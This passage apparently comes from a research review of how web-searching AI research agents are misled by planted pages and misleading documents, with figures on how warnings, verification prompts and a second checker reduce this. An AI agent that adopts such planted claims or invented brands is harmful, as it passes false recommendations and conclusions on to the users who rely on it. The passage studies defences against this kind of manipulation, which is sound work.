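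Warnings are easier to add to a loop. Bi and colleagues told ten agents to distrust unfamiliar brands and look for independent sources. When the planted pages made a bare claim, the average rate of recommending an invented brand fell from 43% to 29%. When the pages appeared to have strong support, it fell from 51% to 39%. Results varied widely by model. For bare claims, Kimi-K3's rate fell from 37.5% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.6-sol's stayed at 33.3%. The warning added 1.8 tool calls per question, increased token use by about 25%, and made every agent's answers slightly less useful.

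Even with the warning, agents searched for and opened independent evidence about the brand in only 17% of the runs where they encountered an invented one, up from 2% without the warning. In 17 of the 23 warned runs where an agent had accepted an invented brand and then found independent evidence, it dropped the brand. Bi and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to recover even after verifying, but their counts suggest that too little verification is the larger problem.

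The wording of a warning also matters. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. An instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67%, but its writers knew what kind of false document to expect.

Zhu and colleagues tried instructing the research agent to verify claims as it worked and having a second agent check the finished report. Each measure made agents less likely to adopt false conclusions, but agents still adopted some even when both were used. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the misleading document. Before the experiment, five models with search tools had each classified all 5,933 misleading documents as false. Three of those models also ran the research agents that later adopted the false conclusions. They could recognise the falsehoods when checking was their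 only task and the document being checked was not among their sources.
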